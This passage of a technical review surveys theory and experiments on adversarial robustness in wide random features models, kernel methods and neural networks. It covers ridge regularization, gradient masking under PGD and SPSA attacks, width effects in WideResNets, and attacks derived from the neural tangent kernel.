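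These points support the claim that adversarial training without regularization does not control the complexity of a wide random features model, and that the damage can be severe even when the attack is weak. They don't show that a wide model has to be fragile, so the claim is narrower than the title's "curse".

### Later work with regularization and classification

The closest later test is the 2026 study of consistent attacks by Vilucchio and colleagues, which also covers classification with more features than samples. The label is the sign of a linear function of d hidden variables z. The learner sees N features, Fz + u, where F is a fixed matrix and u is independent Gaussian noise. This model stands in for random features by Gaussian equivalence. Unlike Hassani and Javanmard, Vilucchio and colleagues tune both the ridge penalty and the training radius.

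With this tuning, most of the harm disappears. Over the widths that Vilucchio and colleagues plot, the usual robust error stays roughly constant or rises slightly as N/n grows, and so does the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until a consistent attack flips the prediction. The total error under consistent attacks, which also counts inputs misclassified from the start, falls with width, and falls faster with more data. Wider models here become more accurate overall but slightly easier to attack on inputs they classify correctly. Vilucchio and colleagues also derive an expansion for extreme widths, in which the trends of both consistent errors eventually reverse. When they trained a two-layer ReLU network on the same kind of data, they saw similar trends to those in the plotted range.

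The setup may make wide models look more robust than they are, because the attacker perturbs z but not the noise u. This leaves out the attack's effect on the nonlinear part of real random features. In the earlier regression example, that part made up more than half of the squared gradient norm. The finding that width is nearly harmless under tuned regularization is therefore encouraging, but it may not hold for attacks on the inputs of a random features model. The setup also still assumes that the target is linear in z.

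Work on lazily trained networks suggests that training time can also act as a regularizer. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 result of Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes such networks less robust. It contrasts this with an earlier proof that training for a suitable time can reach the best robust parameters near the initialization. Both results are compatible with the wide-model calculation, in which fully minimizing the adversarial loss causes the damage.

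There are positive results for classifiers too. *On achieving optimal adversarial test error* shows that, under idealized conditions, adversarial training near the initialization can reach the lowest possible adversarial test error. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for a suitable data distribution, adversarially trained networks can interpolate noisy labels and still generalize well under attack. These theorems show that the regression formula is not a general law about wide models, but they do not contradict it, because they hold for data distributions or training procedures chosen so that learning succeeds.

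The evidence so far suggests that the severe harm disappears once the learner tunes the regularization. Greater width may still do mild harm, at least for classification with a linear target.

### How this fits with the law of robustness

These curves are compatible with the law of robustness, although the law seems to imply the opposite because it requires many parameters for a smooth fit of noisy labels. The law is a lower bound on the steepness of models that fit the noise, and it doesn't describe how well they predict. Hassani and Javanmard measure the prediction error of a model that doesn't have to fit the labels. At N = n and ε = 1, it fits only 2% of them exactly.

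Hassani and Javanmard point out that the two results also agree on the relevant range of widths. Under the law, an interpolator can be robust at a fixed ε only if N/n stays bounded away from zero, as it does in the proportional limit. Within that range, they question whether interpolation helps at all, since a narrower model that doesn't fit the data perfectly may also have a small Lipschitz constant.

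The wide-model calculation makes the connection more precise. If the nonlinear features do all the fitting, the gradient norm is about

√((1 + τ²)/0.36) · √(n/N).

For τ² = 0.5 and N = 100n this gives 0.20, the value in the table. It shrinks at the same rate as the law's lower bound for inputs of length √d. Ordinary training does not achieve this rate. For n = 3d and τ² = 0.5, its gradient norm levels off at about 0.95 as width grows, which agrees with Bombari and colleagues' finding that random features stay sensitive at every width.

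Width therefore permits the smooth fits that the law allows, and adversarial training finds them, at least as measured by the gradient at typical inputs. In this model, these fits are smooth because they no longer respond to the signal. An accurate linear predictor needs a gradient norm near 1, so a fit loses accuracy as its gradient norm approaches zero.

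## Tests on image data and finite networks

The exact results are for squared error on isotropic inputs, while image classifiers predict classes from highly structured data. Experiments on images can therefore show whether an effect has the predicted direction, but they can't confirm the values in the earlier tables. Yadav and colleagues took the broadest set of measurements, attacking kernel methods, random features models and neural networks trained on the same images.

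### Kernel methods against networks

Yadav and colleagues used three main datasets of 28 by 28 grayscale images in ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They also used SVHN (photographed house numbers), five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and three tabular datasets. The main kernels were the Laplacian, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), and the Gaussian, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)). The length scale σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Besides kernel ridge regression, they trained kernel classifiers with the logistic loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines. For each type of model, they attacked the version with the highest accuracy on clean validation images.

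The attacker could change each pixel by up to 55/255 of its full range, or move the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 6 in the ten-class tests. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which took 100 small steps in directions that raise the loss and returned to the allowed region whenever it left. The table gives accuracy in percent under coordinatewise PGD attacks. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and WideResNet is a much larger one. Both were trained on clean images.

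| Model | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.5 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 30.7 |
| Laplacian kernel ridge regression | 90.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 60.4 |
| Laplacian kernel logistic regression | 88.2 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 62.6 |

A classifier that always predicts the same class has 10% accuracy at every radius, so it is the counterpart of the zero predictor. On FashionMNIST, both networks fall below 10% at radius 20/255, while the kernel methods stay well above it.

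The advantage of kernels depends on the radius and the data. At radius 12/255, WideResNet was still ahead of Laplacian kernel ridge regression, by 84.2% to 82.5% on KMNIST and 96.7% to 95.1% on QMNIST. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, LeNet was more robust than the kernel methods to coordinatewise attacks, and on the tabular dataset Adult, a fully connected network was clearly more robust.

Such results would not be possible on isotropic data. A change of 20/255 in all 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 2.2, roughly a quarter that of a typical digit image. If the pixels were independent with equal variance, this attack would shift a linear function with weights spread over all pixels by about five standard deviations, enough to flip nearly every prediction. Yet Laplacian kernel ridge regression keeps an accuracy of 89.6% on QMNIST at this radius. Digit images probably form well-separated clusters,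 which a function can classify both accurately and robustly.

### Ridge and the shape of the kernel

Yadav and colleagues varied the ridge penalty in Laplacian kernel ridge regression at a fixed length scale to test whether it helps on images as it does in linear regression with noisy labels. Small and moderate penalties made little difference. Stronger ones improved accuracy under larger perturbations on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. On SVHN they gave no consistent benefit. No single penalty was best for all datasets and perturbation sizes.

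The theory suggests two reasons why a small ridge matters little. The kernel's diagonal already acts as a ridge, so an explicit penalty has little effect until it is comparable in size. These datasets also seem to have little label noise, since the best models classify 93% to 99% of clean test images correctly. With noiseless labels, the predicted gain from a ridge was only a few percent. Neither reason explains SVHN. The experiment can't test the theory's simplest mechanism, in which a ridge shrinks the output, because shrinking all of a classifier's scores equally doesn't change its predictions.

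The shape of the kernel had a clearer effect. With the Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks but could lower clean accuracy. The direction of this effect agrees with the calculation for narrow Gaussian kernels, whose interpolators have very small gradients at new inputs. With the Gaussian kernel, however, the effect of length scale was less regular and varied between datasets. In the Matérn family, which includes both kernels, smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but there was no clear pattern on FashionMNIST.

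Yadav and colleagues also tested recursive feature machines, kernel methods that learn which input directions matter. After each fit, the method averages ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training inputs and uses this average to rescale the inputs for the next fit. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of one Gaussian kernel from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its accuracy under adversarial perturbations of radius 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%. Robustness also declined with more rounds of feature learning for the Laplacian kernel. This effect has no counterpart in the theory of fixed kernels.

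### The number of random features

The random features in these experiments are cosines of ⟨w, x⟩. The random weight vectors w are chosen so that the model approaches a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel method as the number of features N grows. Yadav and colleagues varied N from 10,000 to 60,000, trained with either squared or cross-entropy loss, and repeated each ten-class experiment with five random seeds.

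Adding features raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images in every case except Laplacian features trained with squared loss, where clean accuracy rose but accuracy under attack varied erratically. With 50,000 Gaussian features and cross-entropy loss, accuracy on FashionMNIST was 89.7% on clean images and 42.9% at an attack radius of 8/255, where LeNet reached 26.9%. At 20/255, the random features model's accuracy was 6.9%, below the 10% of a constant classifier.

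Yadav and colleagues use these results to question the practical validity of Hassani and Javanmard's finding that overparameterization hurts robustness. They suggest that the theory is too pessimistic because it assumes isotropic features. But their experiments don't test that finding, which concerns random features models trained adversarially and without a ridge penalty. They trained their random features models on clean images and tuned the ridge penalty. The theory doesn't predict the same loss of robustness for models trained on clean data.

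The experiments are also limited in the range of widths they cover. The standard training sets of FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST contain 60,000 images each. If the experiments used every image in each set, the ratio N/n ran from about 0.17 to 1, while the theory predicts the most severe damage above 1.

The only models in the study that trained against attacks were the neural networks and Gaussian kernel logistic regression. For two classes, the adversarial version of kernel logistic regression minimizes

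Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢf(xᵢ)) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

where ℓ is the logistic loss. The middle term comes from a first-order expansion of the worst loss. It penalizes the gradient at the training inputs, much as adversarial training of random features does in the proportional limit. The solution combines kernel functions with their derivatives, because the loss depends on both f and ∇f at each training input. The penalty improved robustness, but training on all ten classes took about 24 hours instead of 30 seconds.

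Even without this penalty, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST under attacks of radius 40/255, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%. The LeNet had trained against attacks of radius only 16/255, so the comparison shows how well each model withstands attacks stronger than those it trained on.

### Gradient masking

All these accuracies are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a better attack could find more errors. The bounds can be very loose under gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist near an input but the model's gradient is little help in finding them. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the model looks robust.

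To check for this, Yadav and colleagues also used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an attack that needs only the model's outputs. It draws a random vector Δ with entries ±1, subtracts the loss at x − αΔ from the loss at x + αΔ for a small α, divides by 2α, and multiplies by Δ. Averaging the results over 16 such vectors gives an estimate of the gradient. This estimate is crude, so SPSA should normally do less damage than PGD. If it does more, the true gradient was misleading. The table gives accuracy in percent for models with 50,000 features and cross-entropy loss.

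| Radius | Gaussian features, FashionMNIST: PGD | SPSA | Laplacian features, KMNIST: PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 1/255 | 84.6 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 77.1 |
| 8/255 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 84.6 | 30.1 |
| 20/255 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 81.1 | 8.6 |

Under PGD alone, the Laplacian features seem more robust than any model in the first table. SPSA shows that they are very fragile.

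The random weights cause this. Laplacian features need weight vectors from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Among 50,000 draws, the longest vector is typically tens of thousands of times as long as the median one. The cosine of ⟨w, x⟩ oscillates extremely fast when w is long, and its derivative is proportional to the length of w. A few such features can therefore dominate the gradient, although each changes the output only by a small, bounded amount. A PGD step passes over many of their oscillations, so the gradient at the start of the step is almost useless for predicting the loss at the end.

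SPSA limits the influence of these features. For one cosine feature, the difference quotient is

−sin(⟨w, x⟩) · sin(α⟨w, Δ⟩)/α,

whose size never exceeds 1/α, however long w is. The true derivative along Δ has ⟨w, Δ⟩ in place of the second factor and can be arbitrarily large. The slower features that an attacker can exploit therefore carry more weight in the estimate.

The same problem limits the theory's formulas, which require the gradient to stay nearly constant within the attack radius. This condition holds for Hassani and Javanmard's ReLU features but not for Laplacian features.

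The exact kernel methods showed no sign of masking. On FashionMNIST at 20/255, Laplacian kernel ridge regression kept 51.8% accuracy under SPSA and 30.4% under PGD. This check can't rule out an attack stronger than both.

### Wider networks and the strength of regularization

Image classifiers trained against attacks offer a closer comparison with the theory's width curves. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with width factors of 1, 5 and 10. Their training loss has the form

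clean loss + w · (loss under attack − clean loss),

where w is a robustness weight and w = 1 gives standard adversarial training. Their main method, TRADES, replaces the difference in brackets with a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change under attack.

They split robust accuracy into two requirements. The prediction must be correct, and no perturbation within the radius may change it. Perturbation stability is their name for the share of inputs that meet the second requirement. It concerns worst-case perturbations, whereas the earlier measure of the same name concerns random ones. The table gives their TRADES results in percent, at a coordinatewise radius of 8/255.

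| Measure | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, w = 6 | 76.3 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| Perturbation stability, w = 6 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| Robust accuracy, w = 6 | 47.8 | 54.5 | 54.2 |
| Best w among those tried | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Robust accuracy, best w | 48.0 | 55.6 | 56.4 |

At a fixed weight w, wider networks were more accurate but less stable, and robust accuracy stopped improving between widths 5 and 10. When w was tuned for each width, the widest network was the most robust. Researchers had often tuned w on small networks and reused it on large ones, which understated the benefit of width.

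Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability with a bound for lazily trained networks. For H layers of N neurons, the gradient of the loss within the attack radius is at most of order √(NH). They conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable, but an upper bound doesn't show that the gradient grows with width, and in Wang and colleagues' lazily trained networks the initial gradient norm doesn't. Stronger evidence is that the largest gradients Wu and colleagues found during attacks on their WideResNets did increase with width.

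Vilucchio and colleagues likewise found in their theory that width does little harm when regularization is tuned. The theory keeps features fixed, whereas WideResNets learn them, so the two settings are very different. Still, both results suggest that regularization strength should be chosen separately for each width.

### Attacks computed from the neural tangent kernel

If a network trains lazily, its kernel should predict which perturbations fool it. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this on wide two-layer networks. Let K be the NTK matrix on the training inputs and k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and those inputs. After training time t, an infinitely wide network started from zero computes

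f_t(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−tK))y.

For labels of ±1, the best single-step coordinatewise attack replaces x with x − yε·sign(∇f_t(x)). An attacker can compute this attack from the architecture and the training data before training begins.

On MNIST and on cars versus planes from CIFAR-10, the gradients of the kernel and the network were closely aligned throughout training. Attacks computed from the kernel lowered the network's accuracy about as much as attacks computed from its weights, eventually to 0%. For lazy networks, then, the kernel predicts both the trained function and the direction of the attack.

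Tsilivis and Kempe then split the fully trained predictor into one part per eigenvector vᵢ of K, with eigenvalue sᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ (1/sᵢ)·⟨k(x), vᵢ⟩⟨vᵢ, y⟩.

Parts with large eigenvalues tended to remain accurate under attack, while many others predicted the class well on clean images but failed under attack. At time t, gradient descent has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−tsᵢ) of part i, so it fits the robust parts first. Stopping early therefore favors these parts, as does a ridge, which shrinks them least. This offers a mechanism by which regularization can help on real images, as the theory finds it does on simpler data. The benefit is limited, because keeping only the robust parts did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

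### How adversarial training changes the kernel

The exact theory of adversarial training assumes fixed features. To test this assumption, Tsilivis and Kempe recomputed the NTK while a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with and without attacks of radius 8/255. They measured the distance between kernel matrices as one minus their cosine similarity, which ignores differences in overall scale.

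The kernel changed quickly at first in both standard and adversarial training. In adversarial training it moved further from its initial state but settled after a few epochs, while in standard training its norm kept growing and ended orders of magnitude larger. Adversarial training also concentrated more of the kernel's weight on its 20 largest eigenvalues, where the robust features lie in fixed kernels.

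The network therefore learns new features early in adversarial training, which a random features model can't do. Fixed-feature theory may describe the later phase if it uses the kernel that training has produced rather than the one at initialization. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) extended these measurements to three adversarial training methods and examined the role of batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network.
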